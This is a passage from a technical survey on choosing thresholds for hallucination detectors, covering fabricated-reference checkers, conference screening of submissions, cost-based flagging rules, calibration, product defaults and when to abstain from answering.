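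| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision, but about five in six of its flags would still be wrong, and it missed more than half of the hallucinations. None of the thirteen tools came near a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting the threshold changed little because most models gave only a few distinct confidence values. Smaller models did worse, and several that can run on a researcher's own computer flagged more than 95% of references. Someone using them would have to check nearly the whole bibliography by hand.

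The assumed 2% base rate may be too high. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found fabricated references in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The share of individual references that are fabricated must be far lower, because a paper usually cites dozens of works. At a base rate of 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would fall to about 4.6%.

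### Why detectors flag real papers

When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 run up to five database searches per reference, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 13% to 43% when it could call a reference-checking tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, even though a real paper may be missing from a database.

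To isolate this cause, the researchers replaced the language model with fixed rules applied to searches of three databases. Flagging a reference if any database lacked its title gave a false positive rate of 73%. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title reduced this to 5%, but also cut the detection rate from 84% to 25%. Many faulty references were missed because they have a real title with the wrong authors or venue. A checker therefore also has to look for details that contradict the database record.

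Searches can also fail because a database is overloaded or refuses access. Software that treats a failed search as a missing paper produces a false positive. With registered access and less frequent requests, the share of references with at least one unfinished search fell from 54% to 10%.

Language models also make errors on recent papers, because those papers may not have been in their training data. On 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate was 76%, compared with 41% on older papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have later training data, stayed at 7% and 12%, about the same as on older papers in tests run that month. Kim and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had memorised the records. Fifteen of eighteen checkers flagged all 35 genuine preprints from February 2026. The reason given was often that 2026 was in the future.

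Formatting can also cause false positives. Kim and colleagues' checker, bibtex-updater, wrongly flagged 37.5% of the valid references in a set that mixed biomedical papers with computer science papers from outside machine learning. Some of the biomedical records gave only authors' initials or had different years for online and print publication, and the software flagged these differences as errors. The rate was 11.2% on older biomedical papers with standardised records. Journal abbreviations such as "ACM Trans. Graph." also caused many false positives.

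Missing DOIs may explain why checkers wrongly flag some authors' valid references more often than others'. Averaged over eighteen checkers, the false positive rate was 44% for papers from ICML, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. All the valid references from AAAI and CVPR had a DOI, while none from the other three conferences did. With only five conferences, other differences between them could also contribute.

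Similar problems arise in ordinary text when two phrases express the same fact, as in the earlier example of BSkyB's launch date. They are also likely with amounts of money. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) checks summaries of financial text for invented currency amounts such as "USD 1.3 billion". Some of the source texts contain no absolute amounts, so any amount in their summaries must be unsupported. If a source does contain amounts, the software has to treat 1,300 million and 1.3 billion as equal, or it will flag a correct figure.

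### Changes in wording and in the model

Small changes to a detector's prompt can shift its detection and false positive rates as much as a new threshold would. Kim and colleagues tested four versions of their prompt on 150 references. Switching from the standard prompt to a shorter one cut the share of valid references that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged from 58% to 21%, but also cut its detection rate from 91% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a published ranking is more likely than a published false positive rate to hold under a new prompt.

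Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to a low false positive rate, with a prompt that encouraged it to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. Excluding the 9% of references on which it abstained, its false positive rate was 1.5% and its detection rate was 67%. That false positive rate comes from a single wrongly flagged reference, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

The same model can also change without notice. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same prompt and settings, through a service that relays requests to the model. Its false positive rate rose from 7% to 15%. A team that sets a threshold for a hosted model would need to keep checking that threshold.

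The references being checked matter at least as much. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater had a false positive rate of 47% on the machine-learning references, but only 4.5% on a separate set of 341 references that ChatGPT wrote on 42 subjects. The valid references in that set were journal articles that databases cover well.

### Errors in the labels

Test sets sometimes label real hallucinations as correct, which creates apparent false positives, and sometimes label correct items as hallucinations, which hides real false positives. Kim and colleagues rechecked their data against live databases and found 52 real papers that they had labelled as hallucinations. The main test set contained 27 of these papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them. The old labels counted those 19 false positives as hits, which made the model look better than it was.

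Using language models to check the labels would not have solved the problem. Three models judged the 52 real papers and 80 documented hallucinations. Their majority verdict was right for 97.5% of the hallucinations but only 33% of the real papers. Language models share a tendency to flag unfamiliar papers, so their agreement is poor evidence that a paper is invented.

Label errors matter most when the false positive limit is strict. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 answers labelled correct in a test set are really hallucinations. A perfect detector would score those 20 above every correct answer, so they would be counted as false positives. To keep the count to ten, or 1%, researchers would have to raise the threshold until about half of all the hallucinations fell below it, and the detector's measured detection rate would be about 50%. Some of the low detection rates at 1% false positives may therefore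 reflect labelling mistakes, but finding out how many would require rechecking the labels.

### A two-stage checker

Kim and colleagues obtained much better results by combining database searches with a language model. Their tool, bibtex-updater, first searches several databases for the closest record and compares the details. It then accepts the reference, flags it or returns "uncertain". A language model with access to searches examines only the uncertain references. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, and anything still unresolved flagged, the combination caught 99.0% of hallucinations with a false positive rate of 3.7%. If 2% of references were hallucinated, about 35% of flagged references would be hallucinated, roughly twice the share for the best independent tool.

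The researchers caution that this is an upper bound, because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test and the types of error in the test partly match the checks the software performs. They also included a valid reference only if they could confirm it in databases, which favours any tool that searches databases. On a second set of 831 references, the false positive rate was 5.8%.

The published counts also suggest that the language model contributed little to this result. The first stage sent 237 of the 1,119 references to Sonnet 4.6, which judged 151 to be hallucinations, left 84 unresolved and cleared two. Flagging all 237 without using the model would have added only two flags. The model contributed more on older biomedical papers, where bibtex-updater alone reached a verdict on only 29% of valid references. The two stages together reached a verdict on all of them, but with a false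 positive rate of 18.9%.

### What counts as a hallucinated reference

A reference to a real paper with the wrong conference name is faulty, but an author could easily make that mistake without a language model. Four of the 14 error types in the test combine a real work with wrong details, and they make up about a quarter of the hallucinations. In the second set of references, the two-stage checker flagged 99% of these errors, and bibtex-updater alone flagged 60%. When Kim and colleagues counted such flags as false positives instead of hits, bibtex-updater moved ahead of the two-stage checker.

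ICML, a large machine-learning conference, defines hallucinated references more narrowly than the test does in its 2026 instructions for area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. It counts a reference as hallucinated if no document with a similar title exists, if the author list includes people who did not write the paper, or if there is no evidence that the venue exists. It does not count a real but incorrect venue, a few missing authors or small differences in the title. It also excludes an author list swapped with that of another paper, because this is a common BibTeX error.

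Under these rules, up to six of the 14 error types would not count as hallucinations, but those six make up 46% of the errors labelled as hallucinations in the main test set. A conference that chose a checker by its published detection rate could therefore get one that is good at finding clerical mistakes rather than hallucinations.

Kim and colleagues conclude that conferences disagree about the definition. They contrast ICML's rules with a statement from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which also mentions references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". But ICML's instructions attribute the rules to ICLR's 2026 guidance, so the two conferences may differ less in practice than the statement suggests.

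### What happened when conferences screened papers

The NeurIPS findings became public after the conference. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the resulting debate over whether conferences should retract the affected papers or let the authors correct them. Fortune (2026) reported that a single fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejection under long-standing academic norms. GPTZero's head, Edward Tian, told the magazine that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

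ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and screened them with software that extracted the references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The organisers wrote that the software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references with non-English titles that the submitters had translated into English. The organisers did not publish the rate or the number of false flags, so outsiders cannot calculate the software's precision.

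At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. Area chairs looked at the flags first, and the programme chairs then checked every flagged reference themselves. If they confirmed a hallucinated reference, the organisers rejected the paper outright, and its authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 submissions outright for all kinds of violations, and the organisers say the reference checks partly explain the high number. For AI-written text, too, ICLR had announced in November 2025 that it would use detection tools only to select papers for human checking, because it expected false positives.

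If each submission had 50 references, the figure Kim and colleagues use for NeurIPS, the software would have checked about 976,000 references. At a false positive rate of 1%, people would have to review nearly 10,000 false flags. If errors were independent, 39% of papers with 50 correct references would have at least one false flag. At a rate of 5%, 92% would.

ACL, a conference on language technology, ran its software later, during final checks of papers it had already accepted for 2026. Human experts reviewed all the flagged references and confirmed that more than 100 papers cited literature that does not exist. The chairs withdrew the acceptances, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. Under a later update, the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

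ICML chose a milder rule. Its area chairs were to report a paper if they saw at least two hallucinated references, or one along with other signs of careless AI use. If they saw one problematic reference and had no other concerns, they only had to alert the authors. ICML applied this rule to references that a person had judged, but requiring two would also reduce false reports based on software flags. For papers with 50 correct references, a 1% false positive rate per reference and independent errors, the share wrongly reported would fall from 39% to 9%.

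## Where should the threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If a detector's score is a reliable probability that a text is a hallucination, knowing this is enough to set the threshold. Most scores are not, so a team has to convert them to reliable probabilities first or choose the threshold by counting errors on labelled text.

### The cost rule

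Let *p* be the probability that a text is a hallucination, c_F the cost of a false positive and c_M the cost of a miss. The costs can be in money, minutes or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_F, because the flag does harm only if the text is correct. Passing the text has an expected cost of *p* × c_M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

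*p* > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a miss and a false positive are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false positive, the threshold is 0.1, so it makes sense to flag a text that is 85% likely to be correct.

The base rate does not appear in the rule because *p* already takes it into account. A raw score, such as an entropy, does not. What a raw score does provide is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among hallucinations than among correct texts. By Bayes' theorem, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) equal π/(1 − π) times the likelihood ratio, where π is the base rate. The cost rule then becomes:

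flag when the likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × c_F/c_M

The first factor rises from 4 at a base rate of 20% to 49 at 2%, which raises the required ratio 12.25-fold. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false positive, the ratio must exceed 0.4 at 20% and 4.9 at 2% to justify a flag. A ratio below 1 means the score is more typical of correct text, but at 20%, some of these scores still justify a flag. The threshold on *p* is 0.09 in both cases, but a team that keeps the same raw-score cutoff when the base rate falls from 20% to 2% will flag too much.

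### When a detector is worse than none

Without a detector, the average cost per text is π × c_M. With one, it is π(1 − D) × c_M for the misses plus (1 − π)F × c_F for the false positives, where D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The detector reduces the total only if:

c_M/c_F > (1 − π)F / (πD)

The right-hand side is the number of false positives per hit. Suppose 1% of answers contain hallucinations, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 answers, it will produce 80 hits and 495 false positives. Flagging is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 6.2 times as much harm as a false positive. If it does three times as much, the team would do better to switch the detector off. The break-even ratio is 0.25 if 20% of answers contain hallucinations and 62 if 0.1% do.

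The same detector passes 20 hallucinations and 9,405 correct answers, so flagging every answer would catch 20 more hallucinations and add 9,405 false positives. If a miss does more than 470 times as much harm as a false positive, flagging everything does less harm than relying on the detector.

A threshold can be better than no detector without being the best choice. In the earlier example of Lynx-8B with reasoning, the default threshold gave about ten false positives per hit. But lowering the threshold from strict to default added 95 hits and 1,597 false positives, or about 17 false positives for each extra hit. If a miss is 12 times as bad as a false positive, the default threshold is better than no detector, but the strict threshold is better than both.

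A team with labelled text can use this method without any probabilities. The team measures D and F at each candidate threshold, calculates the average loss using the base rate of its own traffic, and picks the threshold with the lowest loss.

### The cost of a correct flag

The simple rule assumes that every correct flag prevents the harm and takes no effort to act on. In practice, someone has to check the text, and readers may ignore the flag. Suppose each check imposes a burden *r*, an unflagged hallucination does harm *h*, and checking prevents a share *a* of that harm. If *p* is the probability of a hallucination, the expected loss is *r* + *p*(1 − *a*)*h* with a flag and *ph* without one, so flagging is better when *p* > *r*/(*ah*). If *h* is ten times *r*, the threshold is 0.10 when checks prevent all the harm and 0.20 when they prevent half, and flagging is never worthwhile when they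 prevent a tenth or less.

The break-even point also changes. In the example with a 1% base rate, all 575 flags need a check but only 80 are hits, so checking is worthwhile only if the harm from a hallucination exceeds 7.2 times the cost of a check, or 14.4 times if checking averts only half of that harm.

Elkan's general formula allows a separate cost for each of the four outcomes. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies it to software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218.

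It is easy to count the same harm twice when listing the four costs, for example by entering 10 as the cost of a miss and another 10 as the gain from a correct flag. Elkan found a related mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans. Its cost table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Measuring every outcome from the same baseline avoids these mistakes. For a product that blocks flagged answers, the baseline could be giving no answer. Blocking then counts as 0, showing a correct answer counts as a gain equal to its value *v*, and showing a hallucination counts as a loss equal to its harm *h*, so the threshold is *v*/(*v* + *h*).

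The rule also weights every false positive equally. If users lose trust as false flags accumulate, the hundredth may do more harm than the first.

### Calibration

A detector's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 30% of the texts it gives a probability of 0.3 are hallucinations. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping texts with similar probabilities into bins and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of texts that are hallucinations. The average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

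A detector can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. In Cherif's tests on small models, a detector that compares repeated answers had the second-best AUROC of six methods, at 0.638. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but between 39% and 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinations. A team that read the scores as probabilities and set a threshold of 0.3 would have passed nearly all of these answers. Semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527. Good calibration alone is little help in choosing what to flag, since a detector that gave every text the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated.

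*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same threshold of 0.5 can produce very different error rates in different detectors. It compares a language model, GPT-6 Sol, with five decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text. On RAGTruth, where 35% of the responses contained something the source contradicted or did not support, the false positive rate at 0.5 ranged from 3% for Perplexity's model to 70% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Perplexity's model missed 31% of the hallucinations, compared with 2% for GPT-6 Luna.

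When a detector is overconfident, some of its errors are hard to remove with any threshold. Averaged over five types of hallucination, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would not change any of those errors.

Overconfidence can also cancel the benefit of the cost rule. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false positive, so the threshold is one third. A case with a true probability of 0.40 should be flagged, but an overconfident model outputs 0.23 and doesn't flag it.

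Two common methods convert raw scores into probabilities using labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*)), where *s* is the raw score and the software chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down and replaces each score with the share of hallucinations in its step. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling reduced a verifier's calibration error on 484 held-out items from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088.

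Another drawback of isotonic regression is that it merges neighbouring scores, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept every level.

Neither method can fix a weak detector. Platt scaling leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged, so the ROC curve doesn't change either. In tests on questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that the ranking improved only when the researchers added a hallucination score as a second input.

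### Correcting for a new base rate

Calibrated probabilities are valid only for the base rate of the text that produced them. If the base rate changes from π to π′, the correction is:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a team calibrates a detector on a test set in which half the texts are hallucinations, then uses it where the base rate is 2%. A reported probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Correcting for the lower base rate divides those odds by 49, which gives 0.18, or a probability of 16%. By the same calculation, a reported 0.7 becomes 4.5%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, only the text that scored 0.9 is worth flagging.

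The formula assumes that hallucinations and correct texts each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. A new chatbot that makes fewer but subtler errors would break this assumption, and the team would need new labels.

If nobody knows the new base rate, software can estimate it from unlabelled text. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, describes a method that starts with the old base rate, corrects every probability, takes the average as the new base rate and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a classifier on artificial data with equal classes and applied it to data where the true rate was 10%. Their method estimated 14.7% on average, while the older method of correcting the flag rate for known error rates gave 18.1%. An overestimate of 4.7 points would be far more serious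 if the true hallucination rate were 2%, because the estimate would be more than three times the true rate.

Ignoring the base rate can be worse. Cherif chose thresholds on questions where 74% or 93% of the answers were hallucinations and applied them to questions where only 2.5% were. The average F1 was 0.06, barely above the 0.05 that comes from flagging every answer. The exact figure is uncertain because the 2.5% group had five hallucinations among 200 answers.

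Detectors can also learn a base rate from their training data. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector trained on RAGTruth, where most texts contain little hallucinated material, predicted too few hallucinations on datasets that contained more of it. Another detector predicted too many on question-answering datasets where hallucinations were rare.

### Caps, floors and budgets

Many teams cannot put a number on the cost of a miss. They can instead limit the false positive rate, require a minimum precision or fix the number of flags. In the earlier example with a base rate of 20%, a detector that caught 80% of hallucinations with 5% false positives produced 2,000 flags from 10,000 answers, at a precision of 80%. A cap of 5% on the false positive rate, a floor of 80% on precision and a budget of 2,000 flags would all allow this threshold, but they lead to different results when the base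 rate changes:

| Rule | Base rate falls to 2% | Base rate rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of at most 5% | Same threshold, but precision falls to 25% | Same threshold, but misses double from 400 to 800 |
| Precision of at least 80% | Detection rate must be 196 times the false positive rate, up from 16 times | Detection rate need only be 6 times the false positive rate |
| 2,000 flags | At least 1,800 flags are wrong | Reviewers see at most half of the 4,000 hallucinations |

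A cap on the false positive rate suits a product that blocks or rewrites answers, because it limits how often users lose a correct one. It is also the easiest limit to check, since correct text is plentiful. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap for a detector that monitors a model as it describes an image. When the detector raises an alarm, the software changes how the model selects words, which suppresses some hallucinations but can cause others. With a cap of 5%, 31% of the descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image. The share rose to 46% with a cap of 10% and 49% with a cap of 15%, which the researchers attribute to intervening too often.

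A precision floor suits flags that readers see, because it limits how often a flag is wrong. When hallucinations become rare, there may be no threshold that meets the floor, and the product will stop flagging. A floor also applies only to the average precision across flags. If 80 flags are each 60% likely to be right and 20 are each 10% likely, together they meet a 50% floor, but the 20 weak flags may not be worth showing. The cost rule avoids this because it applies to each text separately.

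A budget suits a team of human reviewers who can check a fixed number of texts per day. The software sends them the texts with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues used a budget to decide which verdicts a second model should reconsider. They fixed the share of texts to send because the same confidence threshold would have sent very different shares from different models. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when they sent 20% to 30% of the texts, but for logical contradictions, sending any texts to the second model lowered accuracy.

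A flag budget also caps the false positive rate without any labels. If the detector flags 1% of all text and 2% of the text is hallucinated, the false positive rate cannot exceed 1.02%, even if every flag is wrong. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also rely on hallucinations being rare. Their detector compares a new answer's token uncertainty with that of correct answers, and they show that unlabelled answers can replace the correct ones if few are hallucinations. Neither method measures how many hallucinations the detector catches.

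### Checking a threshold with few labels

A team needs two random samples, one of flagged answers and one of unflagged answers, to estimate misses as well as false positives. Suppose a detector flags 400 of 10,000 answers. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged answers and find 30 hallucinations, which implies about 120 among all 400. They also check 300 of the 9,600 unflagged answers and find three hallucinations, which implies about 96 misses. The estimated base rate is then 2.2%, the detection rate 56% and the false positive rate 2.9%.

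The detection rate is the least precise of these estimates. Finding three hallucinations in 300 answers is consistent with a true share of 0.2% to 2.9% at 95% confidence, or 20 to 278 misses. Even if the hit count were exact, the detection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 86%. Reviewers can narrow this range by checking more of the answers that score just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. They then have to weight each score group's results by its share of the traffic, as in the cardiology audit above.

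The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the false positive rate. If a detector flags none of *n* correct texts, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Testing 300 correct texts without a false positive therefore supports only a rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with none flagged. A single false positive in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

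Measuring detection takes many more labels, because at a 2% base rate, finding 100 hallucinations means checking about 5,000 answers. If the detector caught 80 of those 100, the true detection rate could still plausibly be between 71% and 87%. *Removable Defects*, a 2026 paper on when automated systems should pass a decision to a human, adds that a well-run system stops producing the failures it needs as examples, and suggests taking them from past records, simulations or other systems' failures.

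A threshold should be tested on different texts from those used to choose it, because the threshold that looks best on a sample does so partly by luck. If researchers set a threshold so that exactly 1% of 1,000 correct answers score above it, the false positive rate on new answers from the same source could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing thresholds on 100 separate samples and fixing them before the main test. This is sound, but 100 samples are too few for a strict cap on false positives, since even zero false positives on 100 correct items would support only the claim that the rate is below 3%.

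Teams also have to repeat the check whenever the detector or the model that writes the answers changes. When Hu and colleagues trained a detector on one of two image-description models and used it on the other, the false positive rate was about 34% in both directions, compared with 13% and 20% for detectors used on the model they were trained on. Teams can use a fixed set of labelled texts to see whether the detector has changed, as happened with Claude Opus 4.7 in the reference tests, but they need a fresh sample of traffic to see whether the answers have changed.

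The share of flagged text can change little while precision falls sharply, so monitoring it doesn't replace collecting new labels. In the earlier example, halving the base rate from 2% to 1% cut precision from 25% to 14% but reduced the share of flagged answers only from 6.5% to 5.8%.

### Different thresholds for different text

The cost rule gives a lower threshold where a miss does more harm. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs about $20 in customer annoyance whatever its size. With these figures and small gains for correct decisions, a bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A chatbot could likewise use a lower threshold for drug doses than for film recommendations.

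Topics with the same stakes need different cutoffs on a raw score if their base rates of hallucination differ. If 10% of answers about tax law and 1% of answers about cooking are hallucinations, the likelihood ratio required to flag an answer is 11 times higher for cooking. Probabilities calibrated separately for each topic already reflect this difference, so lowering the threshold for tax law would count it twice.

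Calibrating by topic is worthwhile because calibration errors depend heavily on the material. Across the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. But each topic needs its own labels. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% in each of ten topics takes about 3,000 correct items in total, even if the detector flags none of them. A team with fewer labels can group topics that have similar stakes and error rates.

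### Two thresholds for text that is still changing

If a detector rescores an answer as the model writes it, small changes in the score around a single threshold can make a flag appear and disappear repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with a higher threshold for switching the flag on and a lower one for switching it off, a method called hysteresis. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5, an answer whose score goes from 0.62 to 0.57 and back to 0.61 keeps its flag, whereas with a single threshold of 0.6 the flag would disappear and return.

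Hu and colleagues tested different gaps between the two thresholds while keeping the false positive cap at 5%. A hallucinated object appeared in 31% of the image descriptions with a gap of 0.10 and in 41% with no gap. Gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 did worse than no gap, at 45% and 46%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value should help, so the advantage may be partly chance.

This use of two thresholds still gives either a flag or a pass at each moment. A detector can also abstain by returning "uncertain" when a score falls between two thresholds.

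### Default thresholds in products

A vendor cannot know a customer's base rate or how much harm each kind of error would do them, so a default threshold can be right only by luck. Amazon Web Services (AWS) leaves the choice to the customer by making the threshold a required field in *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the settings for a check that compares answers with a source. The example in AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* blocks any answer with a grounding score below 0.6, where a higher score means more support. If the score were a calibrated probability, the software would block answers with more than a 40% chance of being unsupported, which would be right if a miss did 1.5 times as much harm as a false positive. AWS recommends a higher threshold for financial products, which fits this reasoning because it blocks more answers where errors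 are more harmful.

Some scores measure how much of an answer is supported, not the probability that it contains an error. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a support score between 0 and 1 for how far an answer agrees with a set of facts. According to the documentation for LangChain, a software library that connects to this service, the score rises with the fraction of supported claims. On that reading, an answer with nine supported claims and one invented claim scores about 0.9, even though it contains a hallucination. Google Cloud's default threshold of 0.6 determines when the software must cite a fact for a claim, and is not a recommended cutoff for flagging answers.

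If the confidence score in OpenAI's hallucination check were a calibrated probability of hallucination, the suggested threshold of 0.7 would be right when a false positive is 2.3 times as bad as a miss. Any threshold in the suggested range of 0.6 to 0.9 would imply that a false positive is worse than a miss. A team checking medical or legal answers would probably need a threshold below 0.5.

The base rate could reverse this interpretation. OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about company filings, half of them hallucinations. If the scores were calibrated on that mixture, a statement scoring 0.7 would have only a 4.5% chance of being a hallucination in a product where 2% of statements are hallucinations. A threshold of 0.7 would then suit a product where a miss does 21 times as much harm as a false positive. OpenAI's results table gives precision at set detection rates, not at a threshold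 of 0.7, so customers can't tell which interpretation is closer.

The table allows a break-even calculation. With the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, precision was 80.6% at a detection rate of 80%, which implies a false positive rate of about 19%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 8%, and flagging would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 12 times as much harm as a false positive. The share of wrong flags also depends on the documents. At the same detection rate, it rose from 15% to 28% when OpenAI enlarged the reference collection from 1 to 105 megabytes.

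Whatever the threshold, if the judge model returns output that the software can't read, the check by default reports no flag and a confidence of 0. Where misses do more harm than false positives, developers should treat these answers as unchecked rather than passed.

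## When is it better to abstain than to flag or answer?

An answering system should withhold an answer when the expected harm from an error outweighs the value of a correct answer and a flag would not prevent enough of that harm. A detector should return "uncertain" when the errors a further check would prevent outweigh the effort of checking. Both kinds of abstention can cut errors sharply, but when hallucinations are rare, a system will usually withhold more correct answers than wrong ones.

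### When to withhold an answer

Let *q* be the probability that an answer is correct. Measured against a correct answer, let a wrong answer cost c_W and an abstention c_A. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × c_W, while abstaining always costs c_A. Answering is cheaper when:

1 − *q* < c_A / c_W

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule behind this threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow.

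Chow's rule leaves out a third option, which is to show the answer with a flag. Suppose giving no answer counts as 0, a correct answer is worth *v* and a hallucination does harm *h*. A flag costs the reader *r* in checking and prevents a share *a* of the harm. If *p* is the probability of a hallucination, the three options have these expected values:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Show the answer without a flag | (1 − *p*)*v* − *ph* |
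| Show the answer with a flag | (1 − *p*)*v* − *p*(1 − *a*)*h* − *r* |
| Withhold the answer | 0 |

This example uses *v* = 1, *h* = 10 and *r* = 0.2. If checking prevents half the harm, the product should show answers without a flag when *p* is below 4%, flag them between 4% and 13%, and withhold them above 13%. If checking prevents 90% of the harm, flagging is best between 2% and 40%. If readers ignore flags, flagging is never worthwhile, and the product should withhold answers above 9%. Withholding therefore makes most sense when readers cannot or will not check.

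### Withholding answers when errors are rare

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a rule withholds 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It withholds 120 wrong answers and 490 right ones. Of the remaining 9,390 answers, 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.85%. The rule withholds about four correct answers for each wrong one, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 4.1 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If 20% of the answers were wrong, the same rule would avoid three errors for each correct answer lost.

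The loss from withholding an answer depends on what the user does next. It is small if they find the answer elsewhere in a minute, and larger if they give up or turn to a less reliable source. The experiments described below tested models, not users, so they don't measure this loss.

A *risk–coverage curve* shows the trade-off by plotting the error rate among the answers given against coverage at every threshold. It comes from research on selective classification, whose foundations El-Yaniv and Wiener set out in 2010. Suppose the system takes the ten invented answers from the first section and withholds those with the highest detector scores first.

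| Answers withheld | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 |
| A and B | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 |
| A to D | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 |
| A to F | 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 |
| A to G | 30% | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 |

The error rate rises when the system also withholds E and F, because both are correct. Abstaining more reduces the error rate only if the newly withheld answers are wrong more often than those the system still gives. A system that withheld answers at random would, on average, give fewer answers with the same error rate.

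Telling a model to be cautious can remove right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a cautious system prompt and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wrong answers fell from 73.8% of questions to 35.7%, a drop of 52%, while right answers fell from 24.6% to 10.4%, a drop of 58%, so the answers the model still gave were slightly less accurate than before.

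Training worked better, especially on the kind of question used in training. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for declining to answer arithmetic questions it consistently got wrong. On new arithmetic questions, wrong answers fell by 80% and right ones by 12%, compared with the model without a system prompt. On GSM8K, where the training used no correct answers, wrong answers fell by 45% and right ones by 31%.

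### Scoring that rewards abstention

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in their 2025 preprint and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* with each question. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

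*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

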